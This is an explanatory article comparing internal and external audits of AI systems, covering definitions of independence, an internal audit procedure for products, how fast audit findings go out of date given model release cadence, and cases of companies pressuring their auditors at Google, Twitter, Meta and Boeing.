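# Internal and External Audits of AI: Speed, Company Influence and Legal Force

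## What an AI audit is and what makes it internal or external

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the company that builds or uses it, against stated criteria, with a reported conclusion. Some companies audit their own systems, others hire an outside firm, and a few are audited by someone a regulator or court has approved. The vocabulary comes largely from financial accounting, where internal auditors work for management and external auditors give an opinion that investors rely on. Accounting also has common standards and, in the United States, an oversight board that inspects the auditors. AI auditing mostly lacks both, so readers can infer less from the words "internal" and "external" than they could with a financial audit.

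### Audit, evaluation and assurance

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants. An engineer runs several thousand old applications through it and compares how often men and women pass. This is an evaluation, a test of what an AI system does or can do. An audit may use the result as evidence, but the auditor also compares it with a criterion, for example that the pass rate of the worse-off group must be at least 80 per cent of the other group's. The auditor then checks whether the old applications resemble current ones and writes a conclusion. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) recommends that testers set the acceptable range before they run the test, and warns that a threshold such as 80 per cent can create false confidence if nobody has shown that it is meaningful.

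The employer who buys the tool hopes the audit will provide assurance. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024), part of an AI accountability report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes assurance as "justified confidence" that a system works in a trustworthy way and as claimed. An audit can provide very little assurance if the auditor was careless or had reasons to be lenient.

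Writers use these terms differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or an organisation, and "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training. A more important disagreement is over independence. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a "systematic and independent process" of gathering and judging evidence and communicating the results. NTIA accepts that a company can audit its own system but uses "audit" only for independent evaluations.

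Under those definitions, an internal audit hardly counts as an audit, so it can't be meaningfully compared with an external one. The wider definition allows the comparison. Independence then means freedom from the audited company's control over appointment, pay, scope, evidence, conclusions and publication, and an audit can have more or less of it.

### What there is to audit

Mökander and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit by what they examine. If the vendor built its hiring tool on another company's general-purpose language model, a model audit would examine that language model after its initial training and before release. An application audit would examine the product built on the model, in this case the tool that scores applicants. A governance audit would examine the company that designs and distributes the model. Each audit's findings inform the others. For example, if the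 model audit finds a weakness, the application auditor has to check for it in the hiring tool.

What an audit examines matters because a fault at one level can be invisible at another. For example, a hiring model may rank applicants evenly in a test, while the screen recruiters see cuts the list off at ten names. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when somebody inspects one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. They want auditors to look at the entire organisation, including its computing hardware and safety decisions, partly because a model can do harm inside a company even if it is never released.

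In practice, however, more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3 per cent the full system, according to a count cited in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026). The paper also identifies an audit of software for classifying skin cancers that claimed to cover whole systems but measured only the models.

Once a product is on sale, outsiders can often test its answers without the company's help. But they cannot audit the company's governance in any depth unless the company gives them access or a law requires it to.

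### Six questions inside two words

Writers use these labels differently. If the hiring-tool vendor pays an outside firm to audit its product, Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, would call the firm an external auditor. They reserve "third-party" for researchers who work without the company's knowledge or approval. In the scheme that Bogen describes as common, the same firm is a second party because it has a contract with the company. Brundage and colleagues would count it as a third party.

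The labels "internal" and "external" cover several separate questions: who appoints the auditor and who pays; who sets the scope; who grants access to the system, the documents and the staff; and who receives the report and who can act on it.

Bogen compares two audits of hiring tools that were similar in some of these respects and different in others. HireVue, which sold assessments based on video interviews, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. HireVue published the report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement to see it, and the report did not disclose how much influence HireVue had over how ORCAA described its findings. The other company, pymetrics, worked with academic researchers who made their contract, protocol and budget public. Their university received the money as a research grant before the researchers delivered any results. The contract barred pymetrics from editing the findings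 or limiting their circulation, except to protect proprietary information.

Both companies agreed to be audited and paid for it. The main difference was who controlled the report. Even so, other scholars criticised the pymetrics audit for apparent conflicts of interest, and Davis and colleagues note that it covered only one product because the auditors could not get access to more.

Four arrangements cover most of the ground. Their typical answers look like this:

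| | Employee team | Outsourced internal audit | Outside firm hired by the company | Auditor appointed by a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The company | The company | The company | The regulator |
| Who pays? | The company, in salaries | The company, by fee | The company, by fee | Ideally someone other than the company |
| Who sets the scope? | The company | The company | Company and firm, by contract | The regulator or the law |
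| Who grants access? | The company, often widely | The company | The company, within the contract | The law, which can compel it |
| Who receives the report? | Managers and the board | Managers and the board | The company, and outsiders if the contract allows | The regulator, sometimes the public |
| Who can act on it? | The company | The company | The company directly; customers and investors by taking their money elsewhere | The regulator and the company |

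An outsourced internal audit and an external audit differ in whom the conclusion is for, though the same firm could do either for the same fee. The firm is an internal auditor under contract if it reviews the vendor's testing and reports to the vendor's board, and an external auditor if it issues its own opinion for employers to rely on. Some organisations take care not to blur this distinction. Bogen reports that METR, a research group that has worked with leading AI developers on tests of their models, has said nobody should mistake this work for meaningful oversight.

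A company can also influence the choice of reviewer when a regulator requires the review. When Meta settled a US government case over discriminatory housing advertisements in 2022, it had to engage an outside reviewer to verify its compliance reports every quarter. Meta could propose the reviewer, and the government could accept the proposal or ask the court to choose someone else. Meta did not control the reviewer's access, however, because the settlement listed what Meta had to hand over. A government tester does not automatically belong in the table's last column either. The US AI Safety Institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 to test their models before release, but Bogen rates the arrangement as only moderately independent because the terms stayed secret.

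In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) score audits on a scale of "principal independence", where the principal is whoever controls the auditor. Self-review scores 0, and review by a second team in the same reporting line scores 1. An audit by a separate organisation that the audited company hires scores 2, and they place most third-party audits of algorithms today at this level. A score of 3 requires that someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor, and that the auditor has enforceable rights of access.

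The scale is useful, but it reduces the six questions to one rank and so leaves some of them out. Meta's reviewer falls somewhere between 2 and 3. An outsourced internal audit gets a 2, the same as an external opinion, even if the report stays inside the company.

### Audits without an auditor

Research papers on AI auditing often don't say who the auditor is. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that describe what they call system integration audits, which check how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. They compared these with system integration audits in aerospace, which require an independent external auditor, a recognised standard, and tests of the system as a whole. Most of the 58 had no independent external auditor. More than half specified no auditor role, and fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification.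 Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits "more closely resemble evaluations than formal audits".

The finding calls for caution because about two thirds of the documents propose an audit method without applying one, the searches date from November 2024, and academic databases tend to miss firms' commercial work. The review also puts the share of internal approaches at nearly 75 per cent. It reports this figure alongside the observation that only about a quarter of the documents involve outside vendors, so the 75 per cent may just be the remainder. If so, it is weak evidence about who did the auditing. There is firmer evidence that the field is vague about who its auditors are, which makes it impossible to tell how independent they are.

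### Three claims to test

Defenders of internal audit argue that it adapts faster. An employee of the hiring-tool vendor can hear about a new version before it goes live, ask the engineers what they changed and rerun the tests the same day. Outsiders without special access usually start after release, and Bogen points out that they may not realise a system has changed. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that an external audit after deployment can delay repairs while the harm spreads. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, but they propose a remedy for outside auditors. Conclusions would lapse when key assumptions fail, major releases or serious incidents would trigger fresh reviews, and automated monitoring would cover the time in between. If outsiders can get the access this requires, internal audit's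 speed advantage comes mainly from access, not from who employs the auditor.

The case for outside auditors begins with the concern that a company can interfere with auditors it employs. It sets their budget, approves their questions and decides who sees the answers. It can also pick the test most likely to make its product look good. Farley and Lansang add that company lawyers may avoid finding a problem when knowledge of it could create liability. Yet they also report that an internal review at Amazon in 2015 halted deployment of a résumé-screening system that discriminated against women. That case shows that an internal audit can stop a product, but not how often this happens, since reviews that a company overrules seldom become public. An outside firm that hopes for the next contract also has a reason to soften its findings. It is therefore unclear whether hiring an outside auditor removes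 the company's influence or only shifts it to another point in the process.

The hardest claim is that an external audit changes nothing unless a law requires it and somebody enforces that law. Internal auditors report to people who could fix the hiring tool immediately, although NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) rightly notes that the effect depends on how much management cares. External auditors don't report to the engineers' boss. Cathy O'Neil, who founded ORCAA, has said that lawyers turn her firm away because their client would lose its "plausible deniability" if an audit found a problem it couldn't fix. Farley and Lansang quote her calling this the most common reason she does not get a job. If that is typical, the companies whose systems have the most problems are the least likely to commission an external audit voluntarily.

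The strictest form of this claim is probably too strong. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in pre-release tests, and that the developers then dealt with them. The researchers also expect customers and insurers to favour audited companies. However, the developers that invite tests are not the ones that most need them.

### Who prefers which

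Public commenters disagreed about whether the US government should require AI audits, according to NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024). Business Roundtable wanted government to let industry assess itself, the Developers Alliance wanted accountability measures to stay voluntary, and the technology trade group TechNet thought it premature to mandate independent audits. Objectors pointed to missing standards and to cost, which the US Chamber of Commerce put at "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for an audit. The Certification Working Group replied that this is modest compared with the cost of developing the technology. BSA, a software industry association, took a middle position, supporting a legal duty to carry out internal impact assessments.

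Labour and civil society groups mostly wanted more. The trade union federation AFL-CIO called voluntary evaluations insufficient. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC jointly said they were suspicious of any regime that leaves key steps to industry. The research centre GovAI recommended third-party audits of foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on, before and after deployment. AI developers disagreed with one another. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments were enough for steps such as testing before release, while Anthropic was among those recommending compulsory red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

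NTIA judged internal evaluations "more mature and robust" than independent ones at the time. It cited comments from TechNet, BSA, the Chamber of Commerce, the software company Workday and another industry body, all of which had an interest in the answer. NTIA still concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be sufficient. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) recommended compulsory audits for designated high-risk systems, as far as regulators' powers allow. It also recorded the worry that audits can become box-ticking or "audit-washing", the use of weak criteria to make a system look better than it is. Farley and Lansang go further and want government to mandate audits by professional outsiders, to common standards and under public oversight. They would also keep internal audits as a routine part of software development.

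## How internal audits work and how quickly they can adapt

AI researchers mostly use "internal audit" for any audit that a company carries out on itself. In corporate governance, the term refers to a permanent team that reports to the board of directors and checks how well the whole company manages its risks. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the two overlap but differ in scope, purpose and place in the organisation. If the hiring-tool vendor's own staff audit the tool before a release, that is an internal audit only in the first sense. The difference affects speed, because an audit of one product can follow it from first design to launch, while a board's auditors have to divide their year among many parts of the company.

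### Auditing a product before launch

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by researchers at Google, describes how a company could audit a product while its engineers are still building it. A team of employees that starts this early can recommend dropping the product altogether. The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

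"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" illustrates its internal audit process with a fictional consultancy, Company X, whose five principles cover transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client wants a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth, and another wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

Scoping starts from the product team's requirements document and the company's statement of principles. The auditors look at what the product is for and how similar products have turned out, and hardly examine the system itself. They write an ethical review, with help from independent experts and people from marginalised groups, and a social impact assessment, which lists the possible harms and rates how severe each would be in this setting. The photo booth can do little worse than annoy or exclude a customer, whereas a mistake by the screening tool can separate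 a family or leave a child in danger.

In the mapping stage, auditors find out who built what and how the parts fit together. They read the existing records, including those of earlier versions, and interview engineers and managers. They then produce a list of the people involved, a map of the system and its development, and a report on the interviews. The interviews can reveal choices that nobody wrote down. For example, somebody has to decide whether it is worse for the screening tool to miss an abused child or to flag an innocent family, because an accuracy score can't settle that.

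The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team lists the ways a design could fail and decides which matter most. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method to assess the ethical risks of AI products.

During artifact collection, the auditors use a checklist to check whether the product team has written all the documents it should have. These can include a model card, which describes how the team built a model, what it is for and how it performs for different groups, and a datasheet, which gives similar information about a dataset. If any documents are missing, the auditors can write them or make the team do so. In the photo booth example, the datasheet shows that about 78 per cent of the faces in the dataset belong to people aged 45 or under, which is a reason to test the detector on older customers.

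During testing, the auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the failures they ranked as most important. They might give the screening tool a range of user profiles, varying details that correlate with race or income to see whether its scores change. They record the results and draw up a risk chart that combines the likelihood and severity of each failure.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and agree on a repair plan with the engineers. They gather all the documents into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, and write a summary report for the company's leaders. Company X might release its smile detector after retraining it on more varied faces and making the automatic trigger optional, and it might cancel the child abuse tool.

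The paper proposes an audit procedure, illustrated with invented clients, and has no data on how long such an audit takes or how often one has changed a product. It calls the process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and says AI development ought to slow down in high-stakes fields. An audit under this procedure starts early but does not necessarily finish quickly.

The paper also leaves open how much of an audit to repeat after an update. Raji and colleagues note that AI teams work in short cycles and often don't document their requirements. They add that an AI model mixes its data sources, so engineers cannot isolate the effect of one improvement. A test result for last month's version may therefore not hold for this month's, even if the team meant to change only one thing. A company can run a lighter version, but the paper has no rule for when that is enough.

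### Auditing the company for its board

The head of a corporate internal audit team, usually called the chief audit executive, reports to the board and not to the managers whose work the team checks. Schuett explains the team's role with the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association. At an AI company, the researchers and product teams would be the first line, because they create the risks and have to manage them. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, would support and challenge them. The internal auditors, the third line, do neither job and tell the board whether the risk management works.

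Most board members work part-time and depend on executives for information, so the board needs internal auditors to tell it how far to trust that information. For example, when the chief risk officer reports that a new model has passed its safety tests, the chief audit executive can warn the board if the tests left out an important danger.

Schuett suggests that internal auditors could also sit in on discussions of test results and check whether the company follows its own safety policy. Several developers have promised to pause development if their safeguards fall short. A pause would be expensive, so the staff who judge the safeguards have a strong reason to find them good enough.

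When Schuett revised the paper in 2024, no leading AI developer appeared to have an internal audit function of this kind, judging by public information. The evidence for its benefits comes from other industries, where studies Schuett cites link internal audit to better fraud prevention, stronger controls and better financial results. These associations may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good internal auditors. The studies also don't measure how well the auditors kept pace with a changing product.

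In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) work through the practical choices, starting with a list of risks and how each could lead to harm. One such risk is that somebody uses a model for a catastrophic cyberattack. Before release, an evaluation should detect that the model has the necessary skills. After release, filters should block dangerous answers, monitoring should detect attempts at misuse, and a response team should contain any attack. Each of these safeguards could be audited, as could the decision to release the model. The chief audit executive picks the most important audits, and the board approves a plan, usually for the next 12 months. The paper's sample plan allows 100 days for auditing the cyber evaluation, 100 for the filters and 80 for the response team.

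Gomez and colleagues sort such audits into three levels. Model-level audits cover what the model can do and whether its own safeguards work. System-level audits cover the controls around it, such as access to unreleased models, activity logs and protection against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Governance-level audits cover who makes decisions and who can overrule them.

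#### What the auditors need to see

The IIA's standards expect internal auditors to have unrestricted access to information. Gomez and colleagues divide that information into four kinds:

- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes
- procedural, such as written procedures and descriptions of controls
- operational, such as interviews and incident records
- technical, such as logs, code, test results and model weights.

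An auditor who sees only structural and procedural information can judge what the company intended but not what its staff do. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of the actual work found that people systematically failed to follow the written procedures.

Unrestricted access is also riskier at an AI company than at most others, since stolen weights could enable catastrophic misuse. Gomez and colleagues suggest that general auditors see mainly governance documents, while a few technical reviewers examine sensitive material in isolated computing environments. If the auditors cannot see enough, they should say they offer only "limited" assurance. Access restrictions also affect speed, because an employee with clearance can open a log immediately, while an outside contractor may first need a legal agreement and secure access.

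#### Who does the work

A company can employ all its internal auditors, buy the whole service from a firm, or keep a chief audit executive and bring in outside specialists when it needs them. An in-house team knows the company's systems and can switch quickly to a new problem, but takes time to build. An outside provider can start sooner and brings tested methods, but knows less about how the company works. The British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced function to a mixed one and then to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024.

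Gomez and colleagues prefer to keep the chief audit executive inside the company, with outside specialists on call. That is sensible if speed matters, because the company can audit a new risk without first hiring an expert in it, and the specialists don't have to learn the company from scratch.

### How quickly findings go out of date

An audit finding describes a system at one moment. Gomez and colleagues compare how fast the assurance from it decays at each level:

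| What the auditors examine | Rate of decay | Reason | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High | New ways round the safeguards, new prompting methods and new model designs | High |
| System | Medium | Access controls, logging and monitoring change more slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Low | Decision rights and oversight seldom change | Low |
| All three together | Low | One level can reveal or make up for decay at another | Medium |

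These ratings are the researchers' judgement. Nobody has followed a set of findings to see how many were still true after three months or a year. The order of the first three is plausible, but the rating for the combined audit is harder to accept, because when a test of the filters is out of date, even a well-run release committee can only order a new one.

Long-lasting accuracy can also be a poor reason to rely on an audit. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but it left known software flaws unpatched and attackers exploited them. A review of its governance documents could have stayed accurate for years without identifying those flaws.

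The table shows that findings about models go out of date fastest. Internal auditors would therefore need to repeat audits of models most often, but these are among the most expensive and disruptive audits because they need scarce specialists and can hold up a release.

#### A worked example

Suppose a company audits its main model once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major release roughly every 110 days. At that pace, even if the auditors finish on the day the model comes out, it remains the newest for only about 110 days, or 30 per cent of the year. If they finish a month later, the company has an audit of its newest model for only about 22 per cent of the year.

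The 110-day figure is old, and some companies now release models faster. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes release dates for the models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI released seven numbered versions, including the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex, between GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, counting both. They came an average of 56 days apart. Anthropic also released seven versions, from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, an average of 71 days apart.

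| Average gap between releases | Releases per year | Most of the year an audited model can be the newest |
|---|---|---|
| 110 days (older general figure) | 3.3 | 30% |
| 71 days (Claude Opus 4 to Opus 5) | 5.1 | 20% |
| 56 days (GPT-5 to GPT-5.6) | 6.5 | 15% |

The release dates are measured, but the comparison is rough because Gomez and colleagues don't define a "major" release. The table therefore isn't enough to establish that the pace has doubled. Version numbers are also a poor guide to how much a model has changed. GPT-5.1 scored about the same as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5.2 scored clearly higher a month later. An old safety audit may no longer hold even if the score is unchanged, because the index measures capability and the developer may have altered the safeguards.

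Google DeepMind released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between the end of March and early June 2025. An audit report that names only "Gemini 2.5 Pro" would leave readers unsure which version the auditors tested.

Rules that apply only to the world's most capable model would face a different kind of turnover, because that model changes often. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after March 2023 and that no later model has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

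An annual audit can still be useful. The audited model may stay on sale after its successor arrives, and the finding may still apply to it. An audit of how the company decides on releases can also cover several releases. The 15 per cent ceiling applies to audits of one version of one model, which are the most likely to find a dangerous ability.

#### How often auditors can return

Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three years. Gomez and colleagues report that quarterly audits are rare even in risky industries, because one audit can take several weeks of preparation, fieldwork and writing. They suggest quarterly audits only for the areas that change fastest or after a serious incident.

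For sudden problems they suggest an unscheduled review, which can give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. That is quick for the profession, but if OpenAI's auditors had started one on the day of a typical GPT-5 release, they would have finished around when the next version came out. The 100 days in the sample plan raise the same difficulty. If these are one person's working days, five auditors would need four weeks, or half of OpenAI's average release cycle.

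Only continuous auditing could keep up with daily changes. Software collects the evidence and checks controls automatically, so engineers don't have to keep answering the same requests. Continuous auditing needs a large upfront investment and specialists to maintain it, and somebody has to audit the auditing software. Gomez and colleagues consider it the least mature of their options and recommend it mainly for system-level controls and some technical signals close to the model.

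Changing an audit plan is much easier than carrying it out. The IIA requires a new risk assessment at least once a year and recommends a review every quarter, which mostly takes up the chief audit executive's own time. Risks can change significantly within three months. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which humans were still directing its model closely. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An auditor who wrote a plan that summer and didn't review it could have spent the autumn on the wrong risk.

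### Whether insiders keep up better

The best argument for internal audit is that it gives auditors access before release, including to training data and unfinished versions of a model. Raji and colleagues wrote in 2020 that external auditors could see only a model's outputs. That is no longer generally true. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, METR used documents alone to review how the company had tested whether somebody could retrain the model to be dangerous.

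Insiders have a clearer advantage with models that a company uses only internally. Gomez and colleagues say that current external assurance largely doesn't cover the risks from such use. Insiders at least know that these models exist. But developers may change unreleased models too quickly for anyone to complete a full model-level audit.

A second argument for internal audits is that they can change their methods quickly. When someone finds a new way to bypass a model's safeguards, an internal team can add it to its tests the same week, while an outside firm may have to renegotiate its contract and a regulator may have to amend a rule. But the internal team also has to know what to change. Schuett found that no internal audit methods for frontier AI existed, expected any new ones to become outdated quickly, and saw few candidates who understood both AI and auditing. Outside specialists who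 work for several developers may have already seen the new problem.

Internal auditors can also follow up on their recommendations. In an example from Gomez and colleagues, auditors find that a company deletes records of conversations before investigators can use them, and recommend keeping the records of suspicious sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. A team that is still there three months later can check whether the company has made the change, and it remembers which explanations the engineers gave last time.

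Every repeat audit takes time from the people being audited, who have to find documents, sit through interviews and report on fixes. Too many audits lead to what Gomez and colleagues call "assurance fatigue". Commercial pressure to release can also make auditors rush.

An internal audit can delay a product's release even when the audit team is responsive. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks an internal audit would probably have found flaws in some of the risk assessment methods, and that fixing them could have added weeks or months. He thinks the delay would have been good for society and perhaps for OpenAI too.

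All three arguments for internal audit are plausible but untested in these papers, none of which compares how quickly an internal and an external team respond to the same change in the same system. The arguments rest on what insiders' position allows them to do, and a company can waste that position by understaffing the team or ignoring it.

### External audits that respond to change

Brundage and colleagues propose keeping external audits current by checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would look closely at governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year, in addition to the reviews triggered by releases and incidents. Automated monitoring would cover things that change from day to day, such as the model's settings and its behaviour when customers use it.

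The auditors' certificate would state what its conclusions depend on, including the version of the model, its safety settings and how the company offers it to users. It would also define which changes are large enough to make those conclusions lapse. Information security already has a version of this, since certified organisations have to keep their controls working and correct weaknesses as conditions change. In aviation, an organisation has to apply for an amended approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

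With an expiry rule, outsiders would know when to stop relying on an audit report, an advantage that an ordinary internal audit doesn't offer. Managers usually know when their company has replaced a model, but a customer who reads last year's report may not.

Auditing every release externally would be expensive, but the largest developers could probably afford it. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited external audit lasting from several weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At the pace of its GPT-5 releases, OpenAI would have paid roughly $2 million to $4 million a year to have each one audited. Repeat audits would presumably cost less than the first.

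The most limited external audits typically take a few weeks, while a rapid internal review takes six to eight weeks. These estimates come from different researchers and describe different work, so they don't show that external audits are faster. But they give little support to the idea that internal audits are naturally faster.

The continuous part of the proposal is mostly a plan. Automated monitoring over several years belongs to the top two of the four assurance levels defined by Brundage and colleagues, who judged both infeasible in January 2026. They thought the lower of the two might become possible in early 2027 if companies and funders began investing soon. They also admit that nobody agrees on how big a change should trigger a new review. A low threshold would make certificates lapse all the time, while a high one could let a series of small changes add up to a different system without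 another review. Internal auditors also have to decide how big a change needs review whenever engineers tell them that an update is minor.

How quickly an outside auditor can adapt also depends on its contract. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. Those rights let an auditor respond to a new kind of attack without renegotiating. If the contract allows only tests the company has chosen, the company's own employees will adapt faster.

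### When the criteria change too

In the procedure of Raji and colleagues, auditors measure a product against the company's own principles. This is a serious weakness, because a company that can update its tests quickly can also update its standards. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics find such principles vague. They also do not specify how close a system's error rates for different groups have to be, although they would like the field to develop thresholds.

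The photo booth example shows how this could go wrong. Early in the audit, the documents include a warning that somebody might take a smile as a sign of happiness. At the final stage, Company X could decide that its product treats a smile simply as a good pose for a photograph, which would make the warning much less important. That is reasonable for a photo booth, but the company would be redefining the product's purpose after seeing the test results. The vendor of the hiring tool could do the same with less justification. If its tool scored older applicants badly for "enthusiasm", the vendor could rename the score "presentation style" and claim to have solved the problem.

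Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration for external audits, a practice they borrow from science. The auditors write down their questions, measures and what counts as success before they see any results. Internal auditors could do the same. They would lose some flexibility, since an important new attack might appear halfway through the audit, but they could run the tests they had promised and report any added tests separately.

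The design history file would hold the original criteria alongside any later versions and the reasons for each change. Board members could see whether the company had lowered its pass mark after a bad result. People outside the company could check this only if the company showed them the file or a law required it to.

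## How companies can interfere with their internal auditors

Internal auditors depend on the company they audit for their salaries, their access to its systems and their next promotion. A manager who dislikes a finding, or expects to, can use any of these to influence it, and most of the methods look like ordinary management. The vendor of the hiring tool could use eight of them:

| Lever | What the vendor might do | What outsiders see | Why it is hard to detect |
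|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Ask for a test of sex bias but not of age bias | A clean report on sex bias | Every audit leaves something out, and the report may not say who chose |
| Budget | Cut the audit team from six people to two | Fewer audits | Companies also cut teams to save money |
| Access | Let the product team pick which applications the auditors see | A report that uses real data | Privacy is a genuine reason for limits, and auditors may not know what is missing |
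| Deadlines | Allow four days before a launch | An audit that finished on time | The report may not list the tests the auditors had no time for |
| Editing or withholding | Change "discriminates" to "shows variation", or keep the report from the board | A mild report, or nothing | Outsiders have no earlier draft to compare |
| Careers | Give a stubborn auditor a poor performance review, or dismiss them | A departure, or nothing | Personnel files are confidential and the company can usually give another reason |
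| Legal privilege | Have lawyers commission the audit, so that the report counts as confidential legal advice | Nothing | Companies also have honest reasons to ask for legal advice |
| Ignoring the finding | Thank the auditors and release the tool anyway | A product launch | Only insiders know that the auditors objected |

Auditors usually know when a manager has rewritten or ignored their report, so a leak can expose the interference. But they may never learn that the product team withheld data from them. A company can also influence its auditors without anyone giving an order. An auditor who has seen a colleague lose a promotion after a critical report may write a gentler report next time, and no email would record the reason.

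### Google and two authors of the audit framework

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, both helped write the 2020 framework for internal audits. By the end of February 2021, neither worked at Google.

The dispute began with a paper on the risks of large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Gebru wrote with Google colleagues and outside academics. Both sides agree that Google asked Gebru to withdraw it, according to Fortune (2020). They disagree about how her job then ended.

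Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and that the authors had heard why, The Next Web (2020) reported. In one objection quoted by NDTV, he said the paper left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Information Age, a group of Google employees said instead that the company's internal reviewers had already approved the paper when executives told the authors to retract it or take their names off, and that nobody gave written feedback. Both accounts of the feedback could be true if managers gave it only in conversation.

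Gebru set conditions for staying and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused them. Dean called this a resignation. Gebru says Google fired her over an email to colleagues that criticised the company. The message that ended her employment, quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, partly supports both accounts, because her manager accepted the resignation but brought the date forward over the email. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

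Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal.

The disputed paper studied a whole class of technology rather than auditing a Google product, so this isn't a proven case of a suppressed audit. But it does show how much power the same managers can have over both publication and employment. Data Center Dynamics reported Gebru's complaint that a senior person could block a paper with "zero conversation". If managers can do that, outsiders can't tell whether a blocked paper was weak or inconvenient. Outsiders could judge this paper because it came out in March 2021, but few internal audit reports ever become public.

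### Budget cuts at Twitter and lawyers at Meta

Twitter's machine learning ethics team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, published critical audits of the company's products. In May 2021 it reported that Twitter's photo-cropping software slightly favoured white people over Black people and women over men. That October it reported that the home timeline amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries studied. In November 2022, after buying Twitter, Elon Musk dismissed nearly the whole team along with about half of all staff. Musk said there was no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

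There is little evidence that Musk wanted to silence the auditors in particular, but a company can end its critical audits without that motive.

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published research that Meta, then called Facebook, had kept internal and that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that for most of the other problems in the study, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

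In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told the US Congress that the company's lawyers had shaped, and sometimes blocked, research into children's safety in virtual reality. Meta said the examples were selective and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022, but that number doesn't show whether anyone changed the findings. A month later, a judge in Washington, DC found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers, and ruled that legal privilege did not protect the messages in which they did so. Meta called the discussions routine and said that nobody had deleted any research. The messages became public only because the city's attorney general had sued.

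### How common pressure was at Boeing

These cases became public because somebody left, leaked or sued, so they don't show how common interference is. Aviation has better data. Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises more than 1,000 Boeing employees to judge on its behalf whether the company's aircraft meet safety rules. These employees are something like internal auditors with a legal duty to the regulator, but Boeing still pays and promotes them. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports that the FAA routinely delegates more than 90 per cent of the work on large aircraft projects.

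Four sets of questions to these employees produced the following results:

| Year | Who asked | Who answered | Reported pressure or interference | Feared retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | More than 520 people | 39% | no figure |
| 2019 | Boeing | 60% of about 1,000 | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2021 | The FAA, in interviews | 32 of about 1,400 | 35% (conflicts of interest or lack of independence) | no figure |
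| 2022 | A firm that Boeing hired | 71% of about 1,000 | 13.9% | 24.1% |

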